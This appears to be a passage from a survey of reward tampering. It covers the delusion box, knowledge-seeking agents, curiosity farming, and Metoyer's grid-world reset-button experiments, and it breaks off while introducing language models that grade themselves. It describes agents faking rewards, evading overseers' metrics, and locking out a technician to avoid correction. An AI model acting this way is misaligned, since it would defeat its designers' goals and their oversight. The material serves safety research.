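Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, study how an agent might choose what to work on before spending the effort. They consider the shortest program that can produce a string within a time limit. Raising the limit sometimes makes a much shorter program possible, and each such drop in length is a compression breakthrough.

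The chance of another breakthrough provably falls exponentially with the gap since the last one, measured in bits of model complexity. Each extra bit roughly halves the chance. This holds if shorter strings, or strings with shorter programs, are more likely. If slow programs also count as unlikely, the expected progress is close to zero from the start.

The proof involves running times far too long for any real computer, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also tested the idea on three simple computing systems. They ran between 34 million and 2.3 billion small programs on each, for up to 100,000 steps per program. Expected progress again declined as the gap grew. Other things being equal, they advise working on whatever produced a breakthrough most recently. The size of earlier breakthroughs matters little.

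This advice would help an agent that has never seen a key revealed, because the agent would be unable to compress the encrypted stream for a long time and should give up on it. After a few reveals, though, building devices would be the activity with the most recent progress, so the same advice would favour building another. The theorems also assume that strings come from a fixed distribution, but an agent with a device produces its own strings.

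Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider the worry that their measure ignores content. They reply that an experienced agent can use content to judge which kinds of data are likely to yield more progress. This would help the agent recognise that the next device will yield progress, but it gives the agent no reason to see a stream of ones as worthless.

Changing what the reward counts would be a more direct defence. Looks proposes weighting progress by the importance of the data, with zero weight for pseudorandom sequences and more for things like books and human faces. Someone then has to choose the weights and decide how to weight an encrypted picture of a face the agent has already seen.

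Another option is to reward growth in structure, using a measure from Finzi and colleagues. They divide a description of data into the program that captures its structure, whose length they call epiplexity, and the random bits that remain. The key mostly reduces the random part. The structure grows only by the instructions for decrypting, which also work for the next device. An agent would therefore receive the reward about once for each type of device, although it might still gain more by inventing new types. Finzi and colleagues designed the measure for choosing training data, so its behaviour as a reward is an open question.

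### Real learning of something worthless

An agent that uses the device is farming its reward rather than tampering with it. Its sensors work, its records are accurate, and its compressor really does store them in fewer bits. The cleaning robot also farmed its reward with the bin, but it soon stopped learning much, while this agent learns a new key every time.

That makes the failure hard to detect from the reward, because the agent's learning curve would show one genuine discovery after another. To tell this agent from a scientist, an overseer would have to check what else each discovery helps the agent predict, as the law of gravity helps predict how the next apple will fall. An old key helps only with the stream it came with.

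## The delusion box: which ideal agents deceive themselves

The agent with the encryption device left its own sensors alone. In 2011, Ring and Orseau asked in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* what an agent would do if it could rewrite its own observations. They imagined a delusion box, a device between the world and the agent's senses.

At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also writes a program d for the box. The box runs the program on whatever the world sends back:

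what the agent observes = d(what the world sent)

At first d changes nothing. The agent can replace it with a program that alters only the reward, or with one that hides the world completely. This is input tampering, like putting a picture over the cleaning robot's camera, except that the box can show any picture.

Ring and Orseau gave the box to agents based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. Such an agent considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, discards those that its observations contradict, and plans perfectly with the rest. No real computer could run it, but if an agent this capable deceives itself, the cause must be its goal and not a lack of intelligence.

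### Three agents that use the box

Each agent maximises a utility, a number that depends on its history of actions and observations. Reward is one kind of utility.

| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising | The reward in each observation, from 0 to 1 | Shows a reward of 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observing that it has reached its goal, the sooner the better | Shows the shortest series of observations that counts as success |
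| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of the next observation | Shows something perfectly predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible worlds as it can by a set time | Does not use it consistently |

The reward-maximiser has to weigh the box against honest work, because it may not be sure that the box exists. Let P be its probability that there is a box, and r the average reward it expects without using one. If it tries the box, it gets 1 per step if the box exists and at worst 0 if it doesn't, so it expects at least P. If it ignores the box, it expects r in a world that has one and at most 1 in a world that doesn't. The box is therefore the better choice once

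P > P × r + (1 − P), which is the same as P > 1/(2 − r)

The threshold is two thirds when r = 0.5 and about 91% when r = 0.9, so an agent that does well without the box needs to be surer of it. But for any r below 1, the threshold is below 100%, so the agent can cross it. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to do so.

They write that the agent will use the box "no later than" this point, because they generously assume that a world without a box might give the full reward. If such a world also gives r on average, the agent switches as soon as P exceeds r, which is one half in the first example.

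The goal-seeker uses the box much more readily. Its utility halves with every step of delay. Suppose that reaching the goal takes 10 steps, but the box could display success in 3. Actually reaching the goal is worth 1/1,024 and using the box is worth P/8, so the agent uses the box if P is above 1/128, or about 0.8%. The box can satisfy the goal because the goal is defined by what the agent observes.

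Unlike the curious agents in the maze, the prediction-seeker gains from being right. Each time an ideal predictor makes an error, it rules out at least half of its remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. Suppose it initially assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to there being a box of some kind, and 1 in a billion to the exact world it is in. It will be confident about the box after roughly 10 errors, but would need about 30 to learn the whole world. So it finds the box early and programs it to show something simple, which it can then predict without ever making another error.

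The reward-maximiser overwrites only its reward, so it can still see what is happening around it. The other two agents can't, because they must replace their observations.

### Why a knowledge-seeker looks at the world

Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker has the utility

utility = −(probability the agent had given to its whole history)

An improbable history rules out many worlds, so the agent looks for observations it can't predict. Suppose it knows about the box but not about three yes-or-no facts in the world behind it, which leaves eight possible worlds. If it programs the box to show a blank screen, it sees what it expected with probability 1, so all eight worlds remain possible and its utility is −1. If it looks at the world and learns the three facts, its history had a probability of 1/8, so its utility is −1/8, which is higher.

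In a 2013 MIRI interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said that an agent can fake a reward by manipulating its environment but can't fake knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would put there. He thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial goal with this property.

The argument is weaker than it sounds. Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments". This one concerns an agent that already knows the true world and plans accordingly. They expect an agent that is still learning to behave similarly, but they don't prove it. They conclude only that the agent will not "consistently" use the box, so it might still use the box to learn how the box works. The agent would also have no reason to avoid a program that swaps black and white, because it could swap them back and lose nothing.

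The claim that the agent knows what it would make the box display also assumes unlimited computing power. A real agent could program the box to display the results of a very long calculation. It would know the program but couldn't work out the results in advance, so each new screen would surprise it without giving it any information about the outside world. The encryption device relies on the same difference between having enough information to predict something and being able to compute the prediction.

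How much this matters depends on how closely real agents will resemble ideal ones. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, argue that intelligent agents have an incentive to move towards ideal reasoning. But they warn against drawing strong conclusions about practical agents from such results, because neural networks don't update their beliefs perfectly.

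### Static that counts as knowledge

In another 2011 paper, *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau proved that the knowledge-seeker explores optimally in the long run, for certain ways of weighting the future. But as he acknowledged in the interview, the agent works only in deterministic worlds, where the same history and action always lead to the same observation. In other worlds it might watch a detuned television forever, and he thought "one could well consider this as 'self-delusion'". Like watching the television in the maze, this is stimulus-chasing rather than tampering.

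The agent's formula for probability shows what goes wrong:

probability of an observation = sum over possible worlds of (belief in that world × probability of the observation in that world)

The result mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. In a deterministic world the last factor is always 0 or 1, so only epistemic uncertainty remains. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that seeking unpredictable observations is then the same as seeking information.

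Randomness breaks this link. As with prediction error, a television with enough different pictures can then outweigh any discovery.

In *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) solved this by making information gain the utility. They show that the new agent doesn't treat noise as information and that it learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take. It also avoids traps it could never leave, because it would learn nothing in a trap where every action leads to the same observation. Such a trap would suit a prediction-seeker perfectly.

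*AIXIjs* compared the old and new versions in a maze on a 10-by-10 grid. When one square near the start produced random observations, both older versions stayed to watch it, while the information-gain agent explored normally.

In another test the only randomness came from a dispenser that gave a reward 75% of the time. The table shows how much of the maze each agent had visited after 200 steps, averaged over 50 runs. In one setting the agent had to learn about every square separately, while in the other it knew everything about the maze except where the dispenser was.

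| What the agent seeks | Must learn about every square | Must only find the dispenser |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 98.8% | 77.2% |
| Low probability | 86.9% | 66.2% |
| Surprise (minus the logarithm of the probability) | 72.7% | 65.9% |

The results in the last column varied by 20 to 30 percentage points between runs, so those differences are much less certain, but the reasons for them are clear. Once the information-gain agent had found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn and wandered at random, which took it to a few more squares. The other two agents stayed at the dispenser because it was the only unpredictable thing left.

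By staying there, they also collected more reward on average than an agent designed to maximise it, a result that *AIXIjs* does not explain. An overseer who saw only the scores would have thought that these agents were pursuing the task, when they were watching the dispenser's randomness.

None of these tests let the knowledge-seekers alter their observations. In a separate demonstration, *AIXIjs* gives a reward-maximiser a tile that lets it replace its rewards. That agent looked for the dispenser until the tile was within six steps, as far ahead as it could plan, and then went straight to the tile. The experiments therefore support the claim that information gain protects against noise, but they don't test whether it keeps an agent out of the delusion box.

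### A goal about the world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, objected that the knowledge-seeker's goal is too specialised for most of the jobs people might give an agent. The other agents use the box because their utility depends directly on what they observe. Hibbard's agent instead learns a model of the world from its actions and observations, and calculates its utility from the state of the world in that model.

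His main example has three switches, two of which the agent can see. The agent earns a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the position of the third. It can also use a delusion box to overwrite what it sees. The third switch always copies the previous position of one of the visible switches, so an agent that keeps watching can guess correctly every time. That visible switch follows a fixed pattern but has a 1% chance of breaking it at each step. If the agent overwrites what it sees, it can still predict the pattern for a while, but it misses these random changes and its accuracy eventually falls towards 50%. The box can't raise the agent's utility, because changing what the agent sees doesn't move the third switch.

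The benefit of watching comes entirely from the 1%. Hibbard points out that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model could predict everything without looking and would have no reason to prefer real observations. This argument therefore requires some randomness, unlike the argument for the first knowledge-seeker, which worked only in a deterministic world.

Hibbard relies on two examples and doesn't prove the result for a broad class of agents. The designer must also describe the goal before the agent has learned its model, for instance as "the switch you can't see", and the description must match exactly one thing in the model. The model must be accurate too. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading.

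### Treating reward as evidence

A utility function is hard to write for a vague goal, or for a model inside a neural network that nobody can read. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* therefore keeps the reward signal, but treats it as evidence of what the designer wants. The agent assumes that a true utility function exists and infers it from the rewards it receives.

This isn't enough to prevent tampering, because an agent can manufacture evidence. Suppose a chess agent is considering two possible utility functions:

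| Possible utility function | Agent's belief in it | Value of a neutral position | Value of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing is bad | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The agent could lose on purpose and set its sensor to show a reward of 1. Only the second function gives 1 for losing, so the agent would become certain that losing is good and would value the result at 1. It chooses to lose because a neutral position is worth 0.

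The solution is to restrict the agent's actions. For every state an action might lead to, the agent predicts the reward its sensor will show and the reward an honest sensor would show, given its current beliefs about the true utility function. It may take the action only if the two predictions agree. With the fixed sensor, the agent is certain it will see a reward of 1, but it expects an honest sensor to show 1 with a probability of only 1/3, so that action is forbidden. Losing with an honest sensor is still allowed, but its expected value is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

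The general proof follows the same reasoning. If the two predictions agree, the agent can't expect its beliefs about the true function to shift in any particular direction. The value of an action is then the average utility of the states it leads to, judged by the agent's current beliefs. The observed reward no longer appears in the calculation, so the agent gains nothing by faking it, and the designer doesn't have to list every way of tampering.

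A small simulation had 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor settings: accurate, reversed, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. An ordinary reward-maximiser always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. In most configurations of the simulation, an agent with the restriction could choose only states with an accurate sensor.

The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, so it doesn't yet apply to a long-lived agent. The designer must also give the agent beliefs that agree with each other whenever the sensor is accurate. In the simulation, this required two states in which the sensor was known to be accurate. The restriction removes the incentive to tamper, but tampering remains possible. In the neutral position, a sensor stuck at 0 would pass the test, because an accurate sensor would also show 0 there.

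### An accurate view and a neglected task

A knowledge-seeking agent that stays out of the delusion box may still be useless for its job. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, shows an information-gain agent that found the reward dispenser early while exploring a maze, ignored it and kept exploring. By step 440 the agent had discovered more than 90% of the maze and was still gaining small amounts of information from squares it had already visited.

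A task reward would give this agent a reason to stop at the dispenser, but the agent could fake that reward, because the box can overwrite it and leave the rest of what the agent observes intact. An agent that maximised the sum of task reward and information gain could set its task reward to 1 and keep exploring. Its information gain would be real, so an overseer who checked only that would miss the tampering.

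Exploring can also do damage. A cleaning robot that seeks only information has no reason to leave the boiler intact if it could learn more by taking it apart. Avoiding traps doesn't prevent such damage, because the agent avoids them only to protect its own chances of learning.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a related result about agents that explore enough to eventually perform as well as possible in any computable world. Such an agent must keep trying everything, because something that has never worked before might start to. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of causing some event, the chance that 500 attempts will cause it is above 99%. Cohen and colleagues prove that any event that would show up in the agent's history, such as its own destruction, will either happen or eventually become impossible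 for the agent to bring about. In the case of destruction, they call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world that can't possibly destroy itself has lost most of its abilities.

The proof assumes that the agent can't find a way to get nearly the maximum reward forever. The result holds without that assumption for all the agents then known to have this kind of long-run guarantee. These include BayesExp and Inq, which seek reward but explore in bursts to gain information. The theorem doesn't directly cover an agent that seeks only information. It also applies to events that harm others, such as a flooded kitchen.

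Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving exploration to a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more by doing so. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control, but it is only as safe as the mentor. The performance guarantee is also more modest, since the agent might never discover something better that the mentor wouldn't try.

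An agent with an accurate view of the world might still resist correction. Ring and Orseau considered agents whose code the world could change. A reward-maximiser with a delusion box can get full reward for as long as its code survives, so in their simplified case it behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. The knowledge-seeker must both keep exploring and protect its code, because a changed agent might stop choosing actions intelligently. A technician trying to make it less curious could threaten its goal. Locking the technician out would be tampering, even if the agent had never used the box.

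## A reset button in a grid world: bounded rewards and a cheap shortcut

The ideal agents with the delusion box deceived themselves because doing so maximised their utility. A real learner can end up tampering even when it would earn more by doing its task. Metoyer demonstrated this in the first of two studies from November 2026. Metoyer preregistered both, fixing the predictions and tests before running the experiments.

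The intrinsic reward in the first study was bounded, so an agent could collect no more than a fixed amount per attempt. Some researchers consider bounded rewards safer because an agent near the limit has little to gain from extreme behaviour. Metoyer tested whether a bound also protects a reward from an ordinary learning algorithm.

### Needs that grow and relief that pays

The reward imitates hunger. The agent has three needs: to see something new, to pick something up, and to open or close a door. Each need is a number from 0 to 1 and starts every episode at 0.5. It grows a little at each step, and the matching event lowers it. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1, while a pick-up or a door change empties its need completely. The reward is the fall in a total called the drive:

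drive = (need to explore)² + (need to grasp)² + (need to open)²

reward = drive before the step − drive after the step

The drive starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. An agent that picks up a key immediately reduces its need to grasp to zero and earns a reward of about 0.25. If nothing happens on a step, the agent gets a small negative reward because its needs grow.

The limit follows from adding up the rewards. Over three steps, with D₀ as the starting drive,

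(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + (D₂ − D₃) = D₀ − D₃

Every drive in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum telescopes to the first drive minus the last. The same happens over any number of steps. The last drive can't be negative, so the total can't exceed 0.75. Discounting doesn't raise the limit, because the three-step return becomes

D₀ − (1 − γ)D₁ − γ(1 − γ)D₂ − γ²D₃

and every term after D₀ can only reduce it.

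Metoyer used two tasks from MiniGrid, the collection of simple grid worlds in which Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested variance subtraction. In DoorKey, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. One of the agent's seven actions normally does nothing in either task. Metoyer turned that action into a form of input tampering by making it a reset button that sets all three needs to zero.

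Pressing the button on the first step immediately gives the agent a reward of 0.75. Later presses only return the reward it has lost since the previous press. If the needs grow by 1/160 per step, they reach 0.1 after 16 steps. The agent loses 0.03 in reward as they grow, and a press then returns that amount.

Solving the task gives a much higher return. The task reward is 1 minus a small penalty for time, or about 0.98 for a solution in 17 steps. After the experiments, Metoyer computed the shortest solution for 200 layouts of each task and replayed variations of it in the real environment. At every growth rate tested with the button, the best variation had a discounted return of at least 1.46 on every layout. An agent that doesn't solve the task can't get more than 0.75. The best variations used the button only once or twice per episode and still reached the goal.

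### Two of eighty

Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, for about two million steps per run. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of its episodes near the end of training. In the DoorKey experiment, Metoyer used two growth rates and turned advantage normalisation on or off. In advantage normalisation, PPO rescales its estimates of how much better each action turned out than expected.

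| Task | Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved without the button | Solved with the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In DoorKey, agents solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without the button and 2 of 80 with it. Metoyer had expected 6 of the 20 KeyCorridor runs with the button to succeed, but none did.

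With the button present, agents also did worse with the intrinsic reward than without it. With normalisation on, agents trained on the task reward alone solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the intrinsic reward, with needs growing by 1/160 per step, raised this to 20, and adding the button as well lowered it to 1. With normalisation off, agents with only the task reward never solved DoorKey, so the same comparison isn't possible.

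### Why the learner failed

In 79 of the 80 DoorKey runs with the button, the agent reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 steps. In 77 of those runs, the agent was failing by the end. Only 7 of these 77 agents had partly learned the task before their success rate fell. The other 70 had reached the goal by luck and never learned how to do it again.

Metoyer suggests an explanation but does not test it. An agent acting at random presses the button on one step in seven, or about 91 times in a full DoorKey episode. This keeps its needs low and earns it most of the available intrinsic reward before it has learned anything. Because pressing is rewarded so often, the agent then learns mainly when to press, and the rare reward for reaching the goal may have little effect on what it learns.

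Another likely cause, based on the formula, is that pressing the button shrinks the rewards that guide the agent to the goal. The intrinsic reward seems to have helped mainly by encouraging the agent to use the key and the door. Agents whose needs never grew back learned the task about as fast as agents whose needs did. Agents with only the need to explore did poorly. At a growth rate of 1/160, they solved DoorKey in 0 of 20 runs, compared with 17 of 20 for agents with a simple novelty reward. Picking up the key at the start gives the agent a reward of about 0.25. If the agent pressed the button 16 steps earlier, its need to grasp has only grown back to 0.1, and the reward is about 0.01. An agent that presses at random therefore gets almost no reward for the steps that lead to the goal.

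PPO's small incentive to keep actions random may also have contributed. All the failing agents stayed close to random, so a different setting might have changed the result, but Metoyer never varied it.

### Charging for each press

Metoyer then penalised the agent for each button press. These runs used DoorKey, with normalisation on and needs growing by 1/160 per step. The last three columns give medians from the end of training.

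| Price per press | Runs solved | Steps per episode | Presses per episode | Share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 635 | 38.6 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 627 | 27.1 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 35 | 0.36 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 22 | 0.00 | 0.0% |

This surprised Metoyer, who had predicted that with a penalty of 0.1 per press, most agents would keep pressing the button and only about 3 of 20 runs would be solved. The result looks reasonable because a press 16 steps after the last one returns 0.03, which is more than a penalty of 0.01 but less than one of 0.1. Agents still learned more slowly with the 0.1 penalty than without a button. Metoyer did not test penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exact threshold is unknown.

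A designer can only penalise tampering that the program can recognise. Here, pressing the button was a single known action. An agent that found its own way to reset its needs would receive no penalty.

### What a monitor would have seen

These agents didn't press the button obsessively, though an overseer might expect that of a tampering agent. The table compares agents that had a working button with agents for which the same action did nothing. Entropy measures how random an agent's choices are, and its maximum for seven actions is 1.95.

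| Growth and normalisation | Share of steps on the action, working button | Share of steps, action does nothing | Entropy, working button | Entropy, action does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160, on | 6.1% | 0.0% | 1.88 | 0.07 |
| 1/160, off | 9.6% | 8.1% | 1.94 | 1.14 |
| 1/40, on | 27.0% | 0.0% | 1.84 | 0.29 |
| 1/40, off | 18.9% | 1.9% | 1.93 | 0.60 |

An agent choosing at random would press on 14.3% of steps. At the slower growth rate, the failing agents pressed less often than that. In the second row, the agents that always failed pressed about as often as the agents that always succeeded, for which pressing did nothing. An overseer looking at the entropy would see agents that still seemed to be trying things out, as a new agent should.

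The intrinsic reward would also have looked healthy. When Metoyer replayed the failing DoorKey agents, their discounted intrinsic return was 93–96% of the maximum. During training, they collected 0.71 to 0.74 per episode without discounting, compared with 0.56 to 0.74 in the settings where every run succeeded without a button. An overseer judging by this undiscounted reward might have preferred the failing agents. Those agents had the key in 73–92% of episodes but got through the door in only 14–17%.

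Counting presses would have misled the overseer in a different way. Metoyer preregistered the label "tamperer" for agents that pressed at least once per episode and "tamper-looper" for those that pressed more than five times. All 80 DoorKey runs with the button received both labels. But episodes last hundreds of steps when the agent keeps failing, so even an agent that pressed at random would receive both. Counting presses per episode also exaggerates the effect of the penalty for pressing. When the penalty rose from 0.01 to 0.1, presses per episode fell by a factor of about 75, mostly because episodes became shorter, while the share of steps spent pressing fell only by a factor of about four.

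Measuring the share of steps on which an agent presses the button doesn't solve the problem, because the best policies press it too. On a layout with a 17-step solution, an agent that pressed once and then walked to the goal would press on 1 step in 18, or 5.6%. The agents in the first row, which nearly always failed, pressed on almost the same share of steps, 6.1%. The success rate would have shown that they failed but not why, since agents without any intrinsic reward often failed too.

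### Dropping the key and picking it up again

Metoyer also looked for farming in runs without the button, where an agent could relieve its need to grasp by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up. In DoorKey, with normalisation on, farming became more common as the needs grew faster. Of 20 runs at each growth rate, none ended in farming at 1/160, 4 did at 1/60, 9 at 1/40 and 18 at 1/30.

As with the button, the farming agents had settled on behaviour that earned less of their own reward than solving the task would have. At a growth rate of 1/20, they spent about half of their actions picking up and dropping, and their intrinsic return was between −1.27 and −1.54 per episode. They kept one need low while the other two rose almost to 1. On the 200 sampled layouts, no farming policy did better than the best solution.

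In the other task, KeyCorridor, no run ended in farming at any of the three growth rates. Agents did repeat pick-ups early on, with a median peak of 28 per episode at the fastest rate, but nearly all of them stopped. In DoorKey, farming also disappeared when Metoyer turned normalisation off. The reason is unclear. Metoyer had suspected that agents became stuck farming before they found the goal, but when they started in the goal's room early in training, 10 of 20 runs still ended in farming, compared with 9 of 20 without the change.

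The limit did restrict how much reward agents could get from farming. When Metoyer replaced the intrinsic reward with a fixed reward for every pick-up and door change, all 20 runs ended in farming, even with normalisation off. Those agents picked things up about 297 times per episode and collected a total reward of 77.

Repetition doesn't prove farming either. At a growth rate of 1/20, the best solution Metoyer found included one extra drop and pick-up on 199 of the 200 layouts, because the relief was worth the delay.

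### A reward found by search

Hand-designed rewards may be easy to exploit. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested whether an automated search would find a reward that was harder to exploit. Each candidate reward had four needs: seeing new views, picking things up, dropping them, and opening or closing things. Each need had three numbers, which set its weight, how much an event relieved it, and how fast it grew back.

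One search method drew 120 candidates at random. The other, CMA-ES, also tried 120, but proposed them in batches of ten and shifted later batches towards candidates that had scored well. Metoyer used each candidate to train new agents on DoorKey and on UnlockPickup, in which the agent must unlock a door and pick up a box. For each method, Metoyer then retested the top three candidates and kept the best one.

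The CMA-ES winner rewarded only the first pick-up, the first drop and the first door change in each episode. Only its need for new views recovered. The agent therefore couldn't farm reward by repeating pick-ups, although nobody had designed the search to prevent this.

Metoyer then tried the winner on a harder version of KeyCorridor that the search had never used. The score is the average success rate over all of training.

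| Reward | Average success rate | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.4% | 0 of 20 |
| Novelty | 6.4% | 0 of 20 |
| Random-search winner | 29.8% | 0 of 20 |
| CMA-ES winner | 45.7% | 4 of 20 |
| Hand-designed reward from the first study | 76.8% | 20 of 20 |

So the reward did transfer, but few agents mastered the new task. The hand-designed reward did better, helped by hints that the others lacked. In this task, the only pick-ups it rewarded were of keys, and the only door change it rewarded was opening the locked door. On UnlockPickup, where it had no such hints, it averaged 7.3%, compared with 34.9% for the CMA-ES winner.

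The reset button undid most of this. In DoorKey, agents with the CMA-ES winner solved the task in 20 of 20 runs without the button and 4 of 20 with it. Their average success rate fell from 82.9% to 13.6%, below the 28.6% of agents with only the task reward. Near the end of training, agents with the button collected an intrinsic return of 0.637, out of a maximum of 0.640, while pressing it on just 7.9% of steps.

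Rewarding only the first event may have made the loss of clues worse. Once the agent presses the button, its needs for pick-ups, drops and door changes stay empty for the rest of the episode, so using the key or the door earns no reward. Solving was still the better choice, because an agent that pressed once and then took the shortest route would have earned about twice the maximum for not solving.

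The search could not have selected against this failure because none of its environments contained a button. Metoyer recommends adding to the environments any exploits a designer can anticipate. That might have favoured rewards that were harder to exploit, but it wouldn't help with exploits nobody had thought of.

Both studies are small, and one author ran them in simple grid worlds, with one learning algorithm and nearly the same settings throughout. The button was always within reach, and the second study tested it on only one task and one reward. Metoyer's calculations of the best behaviour assume that the agent can see the whole grid, but it saw only a 7-by-7 patch. The second study's preregistration is stronger because Metoyer published the protocol before the search began. For the first study, readers must rely on Metoyer's statement of when the predictions were fixed. But Metoyer reports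 that 9 of the first study's 23 hypotheses failed, including several that would have made a neater story.

### Bonuses that the agent must repay

The first section described a bonus of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ scores situations, that can't change which policy is best. Researchers call it potential-based shaping. Over an episode of N steps, the discounted bonuses telescope to

γᴺ × Φ(last situation) − Φ(first situation)

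The second term is the same for every policy because the agent can't change where it starts. The first term depends on where the agent ends, which it can influence, so designers remove that term by setting Φ to zero at the end of the episode. The bonus then adds the same constant to every policy's return, so it doesn't change their ranking.

Metoyer's reward is very close to this form. If Φ is the negative of the drive, the formula gives the drive before a step minus γ times the drive after it. The hand-designed reward in the first study lacks only the γ and the correction at the end. This suggests that the guarantee, though correct, wouldn't have helped much. It preserves the best policies, which already solved the task in Metoyer's experiments.

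Most curiosity rewards don't have this form. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found a way to convert them. The program pays the bonus F as usual until the last step, and then takes it all back:

last reward = −(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + Fₙ₋₂/γ), where n = N

The divisions correct for discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 received ten steps before the end leads to a penalty of 0.111 at the end, which cancels the bonus exactly after discounting. An agent that watched a noisy television would therefore lose at the end whatever bonus it received there. The agent's next action can't change the penalty for its earlier bonuses, and any new bonus will also be cancelled, so the bonuses can't affect which action is best. The proof requires that a bonus never depends on later actions, so it doesn't cover empowerment.

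If every bonus cancels out, it can only help while the agent hasn't yet learned that it does. Forbes and colleagues intentionally cancel the bonus late, so that the agent has trouble learning this and the bonus can guide its early exploration. The method's guarantee therefore applies once the agent has finished learning, but its benefit comes before then.

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, generalised the idea by cancelling each bonus after a chosen number of steps. With a delay of zero, the bonus is cancelled as the agent receives it, so the method satisfies the guarantee but the bonus is useless.

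They tested several versions in DoorKey, with a bonus for visiting less familiar squares. Some versions first subtracted the average bonus, so that the agent didn't face a huge penalty at the end. The table shows the average episode length after training, for two sizes of bonus. An episode that reaches 640 steps has failed.

| Reward | Bonus size 0.02 | Bonus size 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 634.8 | 634.8 |
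| Ordinary bonus, no repayment | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| Repaid at the end | 635.9 | 634.7 |
| Repaid at the end, average subtracted | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| Repaid after 1 step | 634.5 | 35.7 |
| Repaid after 10 steps, average subtracted | 37.1 | 38.0 |

The ordinary bonus has no guarantee, but agents with it still learned to reach the goal. They reached it slowly because the bonus rewarded them for taking longer. Every version with repayment has the guarantee, but some produced the fastest agents and others produced agents that almost never reached the goal.

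Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Minding Motivation*, tested the correction on three intrinsic rewards and five MiniGrid maps, with ten PPO runs for each combination, and found similarly mixed results. In the larger version of DoorKey, agents given a reward for rarely seen situations succeeded in 4 of 10 runs, and agents given the corrected version succeeded in 6. On a map with a red door and a blue door, agents succeeded in all 10 runs with the original reward but in only 7 with the corrected version. In the smaller DoorKey, the correction delayed learning. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues conclude that there may not be enough time or computing power to reach the optimum promised in theory.

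*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reduces the interference by adjusting the intrinsic reward only when that reward would change which action the agent prefers. It reports better results than the earlier corrections in Montezuma's Revenge. But the method depends on the agent's own estimates of future reward to detect such changes, and an agent like Metoyer's, which has reached the goal only a few times by luck, may not have learned good enough estimates.

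None of these experiments included a reset button. Taking back the bonuses would remove any lasting gain from pressing it, but the agent would still have to learn that reaching the goal earns reward, which Metoyer's agents failed to do. The program must also record the bonuses it still has to take back. If the agent could erase that record, it would keep its bonuses, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

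## Language models that supply their own reward

Metoyer's agents kept pressing the reset button even though they would have earned more reward by solving the task. By contrast, a language model that grades its own work can earn the most reward by giving itself full marks.

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Its policy is the set of probabilities it assigns to the next token, and reinforcement learning shifts those probabilities towards text that earned reward. The reward usually comes from people, another model or a program that checks the answer. Africa and Ting studied what happens when the model supplies its own reward.

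### When full marks beat good work

They first worked out when controlling the reward beats doing the task. Suppose that rewards range from 0 to 1 and that three conditions hold:

- Some action manipulates the measurement and always brings a reward of 1.
- Every action that works on the task brings an average reward of at most r, which is below 1.
- The manipulating action is always available.

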